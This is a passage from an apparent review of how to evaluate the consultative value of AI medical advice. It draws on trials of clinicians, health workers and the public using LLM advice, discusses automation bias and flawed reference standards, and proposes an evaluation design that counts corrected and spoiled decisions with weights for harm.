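The reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They considered 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians fully followed the advice in at most 195 of those cases, so they unjustifiably ignored some or all of it in at least 521.

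The tool did change some decisions for the better. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri would have sent a child home if the AI had not given a warning. Njeri instead referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. A trial that counts failures among thousands of patients could easily miss an effect limited to a few such cases.

### The same patients in Nigeria, before and after advice

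*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied how advice changed individual decisions at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In early 2025, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. After each consultation, the health worker wrote a plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

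The health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. They reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians noticed much less improvement when they compared the plans for about 450 patients in random order, as the table shows.

| Physicians' judgement | Before AI advice | Change after advice |
|---|---|---|
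| Plan contains an error | 64% | 0.9 points lower (could be chance) |
| Needed diagnosis missing | 43% | No change |
| Needed medicine missing | 38% | 2.5 points lower |
| Needed care instructions missing | 41% | 2.2 points lower |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | 2.2 more |

In 51% of cases, the physicians expected the two plans to do equal harm. In the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original. The gap was about 3% of all patients and could be due to chance. Net decision change, the share of decisions that advice corrects minus the share it spoils, was therefore close to zero. A comparison of two separate groups would have shown only this small difference, and not the many plans that became better or worse.

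The researchers also tested patients for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection. After the AI's advice, health workers ordered 31 fewer malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. They ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary tract infection, and each group of extra tests included one positive result. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, so testing 27 patients at random would probably have found more cases, although the sample is too small to be sure that the advice was worse than random selection.

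The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. GPT-5 classified 53% of them as bringing the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. Health workers adopted about 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

These results depend on who judges the plans. Academic doctors also read the records of 59 patients, selected mainly because the physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in the plans. The share of plans in which the academics found errors was about 16 percentage points lower after the AI's advice. The physicians who had treated the same patients saw a drop of less than 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that a patient was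 unlikely to keep up more intensive treatment.

The health workers knew that no patient would receive their plans, so they may have been less careful. The physicians' plans were also an imperfect standard. But both limitations apply equally to the plans written before and after the advice.

### Members of the public

Patients increasingly ask AI for advice directly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home, name the conditions they thought relevant, and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

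The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared in a model's response to the whole scenario, in participants' conversations with the model, and in participants' final answers.

| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
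| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred before the model gave its advice, because participants described the scenario incompletely or the model misinterpreted their descriptions. More occurred afterwards, when participants left the correct suggestion out of their answers. One reason is that they had little basis for choosing among the conditions in the models' responses, only 34% of which were on the doctors' list of relevant conditions. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were on the list.

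The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the AI users. If a third of AI users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. About 43% of all participants chose the right action, and AI made no significant difference. On this test, AI advice showed no consultative value for the decision that mattered most, which was whether and how urgently to seek care.

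Accuracy tests did not predict these failures. On some topics, the models scored above 80% on examination questions while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered correctly. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results, so simulation is a poor substitute for testing with people.

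In two newer studies, patients used AI before a real appointment. Brodeur and Li (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report on AMIE, an LLM system that interviewed patients before urgent care visits and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, and patients were satisfied. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE changed any decisions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has a comparison group, but those patients used an ordinary chatbot, so the study can show which AI prepares patients better but not whether either is better than no AI.

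### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by deliberately putting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, compared doctors who received some wrong recommendations with doctors who received only correct ones. This comparison measures how much the errors worsened the doctors' performance. To find out whether bad advice is worse than none, researchers also need results from doctors working without AI.

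*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. It reports that correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below the professionals' baseline without AI. The "ten times" probably refers to odds, since a probability can grow tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise accuracy from 50% to 91%, for example.

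The overall effect of such a tool depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose doctors are right 50% of the time on their own, 91% with correct advice and 30% (an invented figure) with wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctors will be right about 85% of the time. If it is right only a third of the time on some rare kind of case, they will be right about 50% of the time on those cases, no better than without the AI. A good average can therefore hide a group of patients for whom the advice is useless or harmful.

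The same review reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often than others do, and that people defer to AI more when its answers are hard to check. Training also mattered in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, but the study included only 20 radiology residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. These findings are a problem for AI advice on laboratory results, because a GP who cannot interpret a complex amino acid profile has the most to gain from correct advice but is least likely to notice an error. Showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably solve this, since explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong answers.

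Researchers cannot plant dangerous errors in real care, but they can look for errors the AI makes on its own. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where an LLM's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those visits, though no patient came to harm as a result. In the AI Consult trial, clinicians at least partly followed 77% of the red-alert advice, most of which was good. The two percentages are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to rely on clinicians to filter out the AI's mistakes.

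### Explaining results to patients

AI can also explain a specialist's report to the patient. A useful explanation must be easy to read, and the patient must understand it, know what to do and be able to do it. Researchers can measure readability with a formula, which is much easier than measuring whether patients understand the explanation or can act on it.

The Flesch Reading Ease score, for example, depends only on the length of words and sentences:

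score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A score of 60 to 70 is usually considered suitable for the general public. "Stop the new drug today" has five words and six syllables, so it scores about 100, which is extremely easy. "Start the new drug today" gets the same score. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so its scores can't distinguish correct advice from its opposite. "Your red cells are small" also scores very high, but a patient can read it easily without knowing whether small red cells are serious.

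In May 2025, Bozer and Pekçevik asked free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to explain 100 radiology reports (*Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports*, 2025). They calculated the explanations' readability, and two radiologists scored them with PEMAT-U, a checklist of features that should make health information understandable. No patients took part in the study.

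| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness, out of 2 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 60 | 49 | 46 |
| Understandability (PEMAT-U) | 90% | 85% | 74% |
| Guidance on what the patient should do, out of 2 | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.47 |

ChatGPT's explanations were the easiest to read but gave patients the least guidance about the next step. A hospital that chose a chatbot by its readability score would have chosen ChatGPT. PEMAT has a separate score for how well a text helps people act, but Bozer and Pekçevik left it out because they considered it unsuitable for these answers.

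They also rated how likely each explanation was to cause anxiety, and counted phrases such as "Consult your physician immediately" against it. Penalizing such phrases makes sense when a finding is harmless, but a patient with dangerously low glucose needs that instruction. A chatbot that left it out would score better on this scale while putting the patient at risk.

A high PEMAT-U score means that an expert thinks a text should be understandable, but researchers have to ask patients to find out whether they understand it. Bozer and Pekçevik cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which cancer patients understood radiology reports better, and felt more confident about them, after an LLM had simplified the wording. This is stronger evidence than a readability score, but a patient who understands a report may still do the wrong thing. The 60-year-old woman with the contaminated sample might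 understand an explanation that her potassium is dangerously high and stop taking a drug she needs. To act correctly, she would need to know that the result is doubtful and that she should have a new sample taken that day, and somebody would have to be available to take it.

### How correct advice fails

The most basic failure is that the user leaves out information the AI needs. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their participants' conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Professionals leave things out too. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, the LLM's advice on tests moved closer to the physician's choices. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from those choices,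 so missing information was only part of the problem. A laboratory AI would often have even less information, since many request forms don't explain why the doctor ordered the test.

Clinicians don't always read the advice that AI tools offer. In an earlier version of AI Consult, they had to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda therefore made the checks automatic, but clinicians may start to ignore red alerts if there are too many. During testing, the tool produced so many alerts about gaps in the patient's history that Penda had to make it more lenient. Long advice can also put readers off. In Kano, 44% of the health workers who answered a final survey thought the LLM's advice was too long and wordy.

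Readers may also not believe the advice. This is hard to study because medical records show when a clinician didn't follow a recommendation but seldom show why. Trust may have little to do with whether the advice is right. One of Bean and colleagues' participants accepted an answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident", while another held back information to test it. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The AI correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from the conversation alone whether the advice was right.

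A clinician may accept the advice but be unable to act on it. Penda at first considered running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was uncomfortable. Penda made the same advice more useful by moving the check a few minutes earlier, to when the clinician finishes each part of the notes. Doctors in the Dutch trial of reflective testing had a related problem, since their plans were adequate more often than their actions, with or without advice.

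Finally, people can carry out good advice wrongly. In Kano, a health worker received LLM advice to confirm that a patient's malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the treatment would have been right by luck. A grader who saw only the LLM's answer would have had no reason to lower its score.

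### Older models and laboratory advice

None of these trials tested AI comments on laboratory reports. The cases in Goh and colleagues' trial included laboratory results, and Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests to check the health workers' plans, but none of the trials compared doctors who received a result alone with doctors who received the same result and an AI's interpretation. In an early article, *Are AI chatbots the future of clinical laboratory consultations?*, Yang expected busy clinicians to ask chatbots the questions they had no time to ask a laboratory specialist. Yang considered the chatbots of the time too unreliable for this and called for better evaluation.

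Most of the models in these trials are also old. Goh and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023, the AI Consult trial used GPT-4o in 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced even GPT-5.4, which Wu and colleagues tested in April 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors, which should reduce the harm from wrong advice. A model that asked better questions could also recover facts that users leave out, but the leading models were still weak at gathering and clarifying information in late 2026.

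A better model would help less when people don't read the advice, don't believe it or can't use it. In the British experiment, the models already named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when they had the whole scenario, so even perfect medical knowledge could have raised that score only a little. The problem remained with GPT-5.4, as doctors often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

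## What goes wrong when speed and accuracy are the only criteria?

If a doctor misunderstands or ignores good AI advice, the AI's scores for speed and accuracy stay the same. A hospital that chooses and manages diagnostic AI by those two scores risks at least five kinds of failure. One is that AI makes reports faster but patients get their diagnosis no sooner, which a large randomised trial has documented. The evidence for the others is weaker, and for some it consists of inferences from how people score AI and pay laboratories.

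### Wrong answers that score as correct

If evaluators use a laboratory result as the reference standard, any error in the sample carries over into the standard. Evaluators could therefore score the answer "hyperkalaemia" as correct for the 60-year-old woman whose sample was contaminated.

Evaluators can also score a correct answer as an error. Some AI systems estimate potassium from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Their reference standard is the laboratory's potassium result, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation*. If such a system had correctly estimated the woman's potassium at 4.3 mmol/L, evaluators would have recorded a missed case of hyperkalaemia.

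*Point-of-care artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for dyskalemia* compared AI estimates of potassium from ECGs with laboratory measurements in more than 30,000 patients. Patients with a normal laboratory potassium but an abnormal ECG estimate had more illnesses and worse outcomes. Heart disease can change an ECG whatever the potassium level, so this doesn't prove the laboratory was wrong. But an accuracy test would count all those estimates as errors, even though they revealed something about the patients' health.

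*The problem with the ‘truth’*, an article on AI for endometriosis, explains that an AI system trained on mistaken diagnoses learns to repeat them. If the test cases contain the same kind of mistake, repeating it raises the system's score. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, warns that a system can appear accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias.

Evaluators can remove bad samples beforehand, but only those they find. *The Order of Draw during Blood Collection* describes two studies of EDTA contamination. When Cornes, Ford and Gama measured EDTA directly, 28 of 117 samples with high potassium (24%) were contaminated. A laboratory that relied on routine screening found contamination in only 9 of 289 (3.1%). The laboratories may have differed in other ways, but low concentrations of EDTA are hard to detect without direct measurement. A data set cleaned by routine screening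 could therefore still contain many false results labelled as true.

Faulty reference standards are a well-documented general problem, but any estimate of how much they inflate the scores of AI that advises on laboratory results is an inference.

### Two systems and 1,000 high potassium results

An invented example shows how much the choice of reference standard can matter. Of 1,000 high potassium results, 700 are true and 300 are false. System A reads the numbers with 99% accuracy and never flags a sample. System B reads them with 97% accuracy, but first flags 80% of the false results and 5% of the true ones for a new sample. Doctors follow both systems exactly, and the new samples always give correct results.

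System A classifies 99% of the 300 false results as high, which leads to 297 needless treatments. It misreads 1% of the 700 true results, missing 7 patients who need treatment. System B flags 240 of the false results and classifies 97% of the other 60 as high, which leads to 58 needless treatments. It also flags 35 true results, which delays treatment for those patients, and misreads 3% of the other 665, missing 20 patients who need it.

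| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless treatments | 297 | 58 |
| True cases missed | 7 | 20 |
| True cases delayed | 0 | 35 |
| New samples requested | 0 | 275 |
| Accuracy against the laboratory's number, counting flags as errors | 99% | 70% |
| Accuracy against the patient's real potassium, counting flags as "not high" | 70% | 89% |

Evaluators would choose System A if their reference standard were the laboratory's number, but System B if it were the patient's actual potassium level.

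Even the better standard treats every error as equally bad. Compared with A, System B avoids 239 needless treatments but misses 13 more true cases and delays 35, or 48 in all. Since 239 divided by 48 is about 5, B is better if a missed or delayed case is less than about five times as bad as a needless treatment. This calculation gives a short delay the same weight as a missed case. If a delay is only a tenth as bad, B remains better until a missed case is more than 14 times as bad as a needless treatment.

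These thresholds don't show which system a hospital should choose. Stephan and colleagues warn that treating a falsely high potassium is risky but don't say how often it causes harm. True hyperkalaemia can be fatal, so a missed case could well be more than five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

The answer also depends on how common false results are, so the same software could help one hospital and harm another. The rate in the example, 300 in 1,000, is close to the 35% in the Basel study, which included only emergency patients whose doctors had ordered a second test. If only 30 of the 1,000 results were false, System B would avoid about 24 needless treatments but miss or delay about 66 more true cases. It would then be worse unless a needless treatment were nearly three times as bad as a missed or delayed case.

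The most optimistic assumption about System B is that it flags so few true results. In Basel, 69% of the false results came from samples with haemolysis, which laboratories can detect automatically. But haemolysis is also common in other samples. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* cites a study that found some degree of it in 32% of all samples from one emergency department. A simple rule that flagged 69% of the false results and 32% of the true ones would delay treatment for 224 patients who needed it. A system with this rule and System B's reading accuracy would avoid about 207 needless treatments but miss or delay about 231 more true cases than System A.

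### Faster reports and the same wait

A faster report helps a patient only if the next step can happen sooner. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this at five English hospital trusts, using 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care. On randomly chosen days, AI alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report those first. On the other days, staff could still see the AI's findings but received no alert.

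| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Urgent referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-day reduction in the time to diagnosis, so it could not have detected a very small benefit. But even with the full 13 hours, patients would have gained only about half a day out of more than six weeks.

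Most of the wait came after the X-ray report. In April 2025, the median wait in England was 2 days for this kind of report and 15 days for a chest CT. National guidance recommends a CT on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but only 172 patients in the trial had a same-day CT.

Prioritisation may have had some effect. About 3.4% of patients had a CT within 14 days when AI set the priorities, compared with 3.0% when it did not. The alerts may have brought some scans forward or led to extra ones, but the researchers found no clear improvement in the time to diagnosis or the stage of the cancers.

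In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings straight for a CT. This changed the step that had kept patients waiting, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The study included only 49 cancers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Speed can matter more when a team is ready to act. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that, in one group of stroke patients, software that detected blocked arteries was linked to clot removal starting 23 minutes sooner after arrival. Other improvements are harder to attribute to AI. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a hospital where reports became faster after AI triage was introduced, but the hospital also adopted report templates and a new way of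 assigning work at the same time.

Laboratory targets can also exclude the delays that matter most. British laboratories often measure turnaround time from when staff register a sample, which leaves out collection and transport, according to IBMS's *Review 2026* (2026), a review of pathology services for the Institute of Biomedical Science. The standard for potassium is one hour for urgent tests and six hours for routine ones. The result for the woman in the first section came 45 minutes after the sample arrived, which would meet even the urgent standard, but more than three hours after the nurse drew the blood.

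The IBMS recommends also measuring the time from the request or blood draw until someone communicates the result. This would show transport delays, but not whether a doctor acted on the result.

### Advice that nobody counts

A specialist who spends ten minutes on the phone may prevent a needless treatment, but the call doesn't make reports faster or measurements more accurate. It may not even appear in the records. In *A survey of laboratory practice in the clinical authorization and reporting*, a British survey from 2003, laboratories reported difficulty recording the clinical advice they gave. Kilpatrick adds that staff often fit calls around planned work because they cannot predict when doctors will ask for help.

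Managers under pressure to cut costs can easily reduce work that leaves so little trace. Cost per test, a common measure of efficiency, can make useful advice look wasteful. Suppose a laboratory performs a million tests a year at an average cost of £2.20, or £2.2 million in total. Its specialists persuade doctors not to order 50,000 needless tests, saving 50p in materials on each. Total spending falls by £25,000, but the cost per test rises to £2.29 because the laboratory must still pay for its staff and equipment.

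Payment per test could strengthen this incentive, because a laboratory that talks a doctor out of a test would lose income. The IBMS wants the health service to develop a price for each test, starting with those ordered by GPs and community services. At first, providers would compare these prices with their own costs, and payments would not change. The price would fall steeply above an agreed volume, which would reduce the reward for doing more tests.

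The IBMS also sees a danger in judging laboratories by unit cost. It warns that prices set too low could lead them to cut training and supervision, and it wants safeguards for quality and staffing. It adds that test prices in some countries may not include the time specialists spend on interpretation.

AI could free specialists to give more advice, but only if hospitals let them spend the saved time that way. The IBMS notes that productivity gains currently tend to reduce the cost per test instead of creating spare capacity. If an AI system saves each specialist an hour a day, a hospital might respond by employing fewer specialists.

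The claim that laboratories cut advice because nobody counts it is an inference. The 2003 survey documents how hard it is to record advice, and Kilpatrick describes the pressure on specialists' time but attributes it mainly to the growing number of tests.

### Guessing instead of asking

Many tests of AI give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Under this rule, a system that is 70% sure a high potassium is real scores 0.7 points on average if it answers "hyperkalaemia". It gets nothing for asking how the nurse took the blood. Even a system that is 10% sure will score higher on average by guessing than by asking.

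A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each one costs four points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so asking is better. More generally, if a correct answer earns one point, a question earns none and a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing pays only when

probability of being right > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and declining to answer scores zero, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Evaluators could set a higher penalty for wrong advice that might kill a patient than for wrong advice that might lead to an extra blood test.

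Existing tests, such as single-message benchmarks, often give models no chance to ask questions, and the leading models are weak at gathering and clarifying information. This weakness may arise because scoring discourages questions, but it could also have other causes, such as a lack of good examples in the models' training data.

Too many questions would also be a problem, since busy doctors might stop answering them. AI could find some of the missing facts itself. Kilpatrick expects it to be able to combine clinical, pharmacy and laboratory records that few human specialists would have time to collect. But it would still have to ask about anything nobody had written down, such as whether the nurse had taken the caps off the tubes.

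### Findings that lead to more tests

Neither sensitivity nor specificity penalises a real but harmless finding that leads to a scan, another blood test or weeks of worry.

False findings also add up when software checks for many abnormalities, just as they do when a doctor orders many blood tests. The program in the English lung cancer trial checked for 29 kinds. If such a program had 98% specificity for each kind and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false finding in a healthy person would be 1 − 0.98²⁹, or about 44%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but high specificity for each finding doesn't guarantee few false alarms per patient.

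In the trial, the AI's result differed from the human report on 28,261 X-rays, 30.3% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that required action in 21,511, or 81%. Woznitza and colleagues state in their summary that 6,750 X-rays had findings that required action. That number seems to include the 1,756 that nobody reviewed, because the experts recommended action on 4,994. Most of those (3,077) were incidental findings for primary care.

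Staff told the researchers that they could dismiss most false findings quickly, so the extra work may have been modest. But dismissing AI findings also has risks. In 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal and the human report had not. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. The AI had not necessarily detected the cancer, because any finding, including an enlarged heart, counted as abnormal.

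Blood tests can set off similar chains of events. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* reports that clinicians often repeat the test when haemolysis produces a high potassium, which can mean more blood draws and a longer hospital stay. The woman whose diluted sample gave a haemoglobin of 5 had a transfusion and a camera examination of her stomach. Misleading findings are well documented as a cause of further tests and treatment, but the claim that choosing AI by its accuracy makes this more common is an inference.

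### The case for fewer comments

More advice from specialists is one possible remedy, but it has drawbacks too, which Kilpatrick describes in his draft guideline for the Royal College of Pathologists. The College put the draft out for consultation in September 2026 and had apparently not published a final version by early December, so the recommendations could still change.

The main problem is workload. The number of laboratory tests ordered in British primary care grew by an average of 8.7% a year between 2000 and 2016, and the number of clinical staff in laboratories did not keep pace. About half of pathologists are at least 50, and 40% want to reduce their hours within five years. As specialists comment on more routine results, they have less time for the difficult ones.

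Comments can also delay results. Many laboratories hold back only abnormal results for a specialist to review, so the patients who wait are often those who most need a quick answer. If the specialist leaves at 17:00 on Friday and returns at 9:00 on Monday, a result that arrives just after 17:00 on Friday waits nearly 64 hours. In the 2003 survey, only 17% of laboratories had arranged for this review outside normal hours.

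In the potassium example, a laboratory that held all 1,000 high results for review would delay 700 true ones to catch 300 false ones. With System B, it would hold only the 275 flagged results, 35 of which are true. It could also release the flagged results immediately with a warning that the sample may be unreliable. The doctor could then examine the patient and decide whether treatment can wait for a new sample.

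Another option is to release results first and add comments later. This avoids the delay, but Kilpatrick notes that nobody knows how useful the later reports are, or whether doctors act on them in the same way. A doctor may already have treated the patient or may never open the second report.

Comments can be wrong, especially when the specialist knows little about the patient. Kilpatrick argues that a mistake may do the most harm when the doctor depends on the comment to understand the result. The same is true of AI advice, because automation bias can lead a doctor to accept a mistake. Patients may now see a wrong comment when the doctor does, or sooner.

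Kilpatrick therefore suggests that laboratories consider dropping some of the comments that specialists add by hand. The best candidates are comments on tests that most doctors can interpret themselves, such as thyroid function tests, for which the evidence that comments help is mixed. Before dropping any, a laboratory should normally assess the risk and consult the doctors who use them.

Reports could instead link to guidance with flow diagrams for common situations, which would give doctors more detail than a short comment and let them apply what they know about the patient. The time saved could go towards direct consultation. Some laboratories already take clinical questions by email, and staff answer the non-urgent ones at planned times. Kilpatrick also raises the possibility of letting patients contact the laboratory, but wants a controlled pilot first.

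In a direct consultation, a specialist can ask for missing information, which isn't possible in a written comment. But consultation depends on doctors realising that they need help. A doctor who is sure that a falsely high potassium result of 6.3 is real has no reason to call, and would be more likely to notice a warning on the report.

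## How could an evaluation measure consultative value?

An evaluation can measure consultative value by recording what doctors decide with and without advice, then judging which decisions are better for the patient. Researchers have already used most of the methods this requires, but in separate studies. The design proposed below combines them, and no published trial of laboratory advice seems to have used the whole design.

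| Part of the design | Where it already exists | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from real doctors | Wu and colleagues' Stanford benchmark | Unsuitable tests, bad samples and results that nobody asked about |
| Decisions recorded before and after advice | The study in Kano, Nigeria | Laboratory comments, and a comparison group that reconsiders without advice |
| Judges who don't know which doctors had advice | The Dutch trial of reflective testing | Separate counts of corrected and spoiled decisions |
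| Weights for harm | Wu and colleagues' scoring of AI answers | The same weights applied to changes in doctors' decisions |
| AI running unseen alongside normal care | The British test of Google's mammography system | A check on how often the AI would comment |

### Choosing the cases

Evaluators can take cases from the questions doctors already ask the laboratory by phone and email. They also need a random sample of reports that prompted no question, because doctors who don't realise they need help won't ask. They can assemble at least five kinds of case from these two sources.

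| Kind of case | Example | Best advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good result that the doctor can't interpret | An unusual amino acid profile | Explain it and propose the next step |
| Bad sample | The 60-year-old woman's contaminated potassium | Don't treat yet, and repeat the test today |
| Unsuitable test | Serum iron ordered to look for iron deficiency | Add ferritin, which answers the question better |
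| Missing fact | Low TSH in a patient on thyroxine, with no history given | Ask about thyroid cancer before suggesting a lower dose |
| No help needed | Normal results from a routine check | No comment |

Routine records miss many bad samples, so evaluators should use cases in which someone measured EDTA directly or drew a new sample soon afterwards.

For the cases with a missing fact, evaluators can keep that fact in a separate file and release it only if the adviser asks for it. If the file has no answer, the reply should be "not known" rather than an invented result like those in Microsoft's diagnostic exercise.

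Bad samples are rare, so a useful test set has to contain a much larger share of them than a laboratory normally sees, which can distort the average result. Suppose bad samples make up 25% of the test cases but only 1% of reports in practice, and AI comments raise the share of good decisions by 40 percentage points when the sample is bad but lower it by 1 point otherwise, because needless comments occasionally mislead. On the test set, the average change is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 1, a gain of about 9 points. In practice, it would be 0.01 × 40 − 0.99 × 1, a loss of about 0.6 points. Evaluators should therefore publish a result for each kind of case and an average weighted by how common each kind is in practice.

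### What the doctors receive

The evaluation compares four versions of the same report:

- the result alone
- the result with a standard comment that a fixed rule selects
- the result with a specialist's comment
- the result with an AI comment

Comparing the AI comment with the result alone measures the AI's consultative value. Standard comments cost almost nothing, so a laboratory that already uses them also needs to know whether the AI's comments are better. Comparing the AI comment with a specialist's shows whether AI could take over some of the specialist's work. Many laboratories would rather have a specialist check the AI's drafts. Testing that would require a fifth version, because the other four can't show whether the specialist would catch the AI's mistakes or approve them without much thought.

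The specialist and the AI should write their comments using the same information about the patient and the same length limit, such as the 250 characters suggested for quality assessment schemes. At first, doctors shouldn't know who wrote each comment, so that their opinion of AI doesn't affect the result. A later stage should label the AI's comments, because doctors will see that label in practice and it may change how much they trust the advice.

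Murphy criticised the Dutch trial because nobody could separate the effect of the comments from that of the added tests. An evaluation can easily avoid this problem by allowing either all advisers or none of them to add tests. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad also recommend fixing and documenting the model's version, its instructions and the settings that control how it generates text, because a change in any of them can change the answer.

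### Decisions corrected and spoiled

Advice can do four things to a decision. It can correct a bad one, spoil a good one, leave a good one alone or fail to improve a bad one. Net decision change counts only the first two:

net decision change = share of decisions corrected − share of decisions spoiled

In the Dutch trial, adequate actions rose 23 points, from 47% to 70%, which fits all three rows of the table. The trial couldn't separate the two shares because it used a parallel-group design, in which one group gets the advice and another doesn't.

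| Possibility, per 100 decisions | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice does no harm | 23 | 0 | +23 |
| Advice does some harm | 33 | 10 | +23 |
| Advice does as much harm as the figures allow | 53 | 30 | +23 |

The last row is the limit because only 53 decisions were bad at first. If advice corrected all 53 and 70 decisions ended up good, only 17 of the original 47 good decisions could have stayed good.

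Counting spoiled decisions separately from corrected ones helps evaluators improve the advice. If the advice spoils 10 decisions in 100, they can read those cases and look for a common cause, such as advice on thyroxine for patients who have had thyroid cancer. If it spoils none, they should work on the bad decisions it failed to correct.

Paired vignettes can distinguish comments that correct a doctor's wrong decision from comments that spoil a right one. Each doctor reads a written case with only the result and records a decision, then reads the comment and records a second decision, so evaluators can see every change.

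This design is less realistic than clinical practice. No patient is waiting, and the doctor reads a comment that they might not have opened in a busy clinic. Doctors may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, which could make the advice look less useful than it is. The opposite bias could arise if doctors put less thought into their first answer because they know advice is coming, as one pathologist did in the Articulate Pro study.

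Some doctors also improve their answers by thinking again, so a comparison group should reconsider each case without receiving anything new. If this group corrects 6 decisions in 100 and changes 2 from right to wrong, its net gain is 4 percentage points. If the group that receives advice has a net gain of 23 points, about 19 of those points would be due to the advice.

A parallel-group trial in real care and a set of paired vignettes make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If both show a similar net change in similar cases, the vignettes' split between corrected and spoiled decisions is more believable. If the vignettes show a gain of 20 points and the trial shows 2, then probably doctors are ignoring the comments, they can't act on them, or the written cases were unlike real ones.

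### Weights for harm

Net decision change counts a needless repeat cholesterol test the same as a needless emergency treatment. Evaluators can correct this by weighting each changed decision by the harm it avoided or caused. For AI answers, Wu and colleagues use weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate harm and 24 for severe harm. The table applies these weights to invented results for 100 decisions.

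| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Decisions | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 25 | 7 | 1 | 33 | 105 |
| Spoiled | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 109 |
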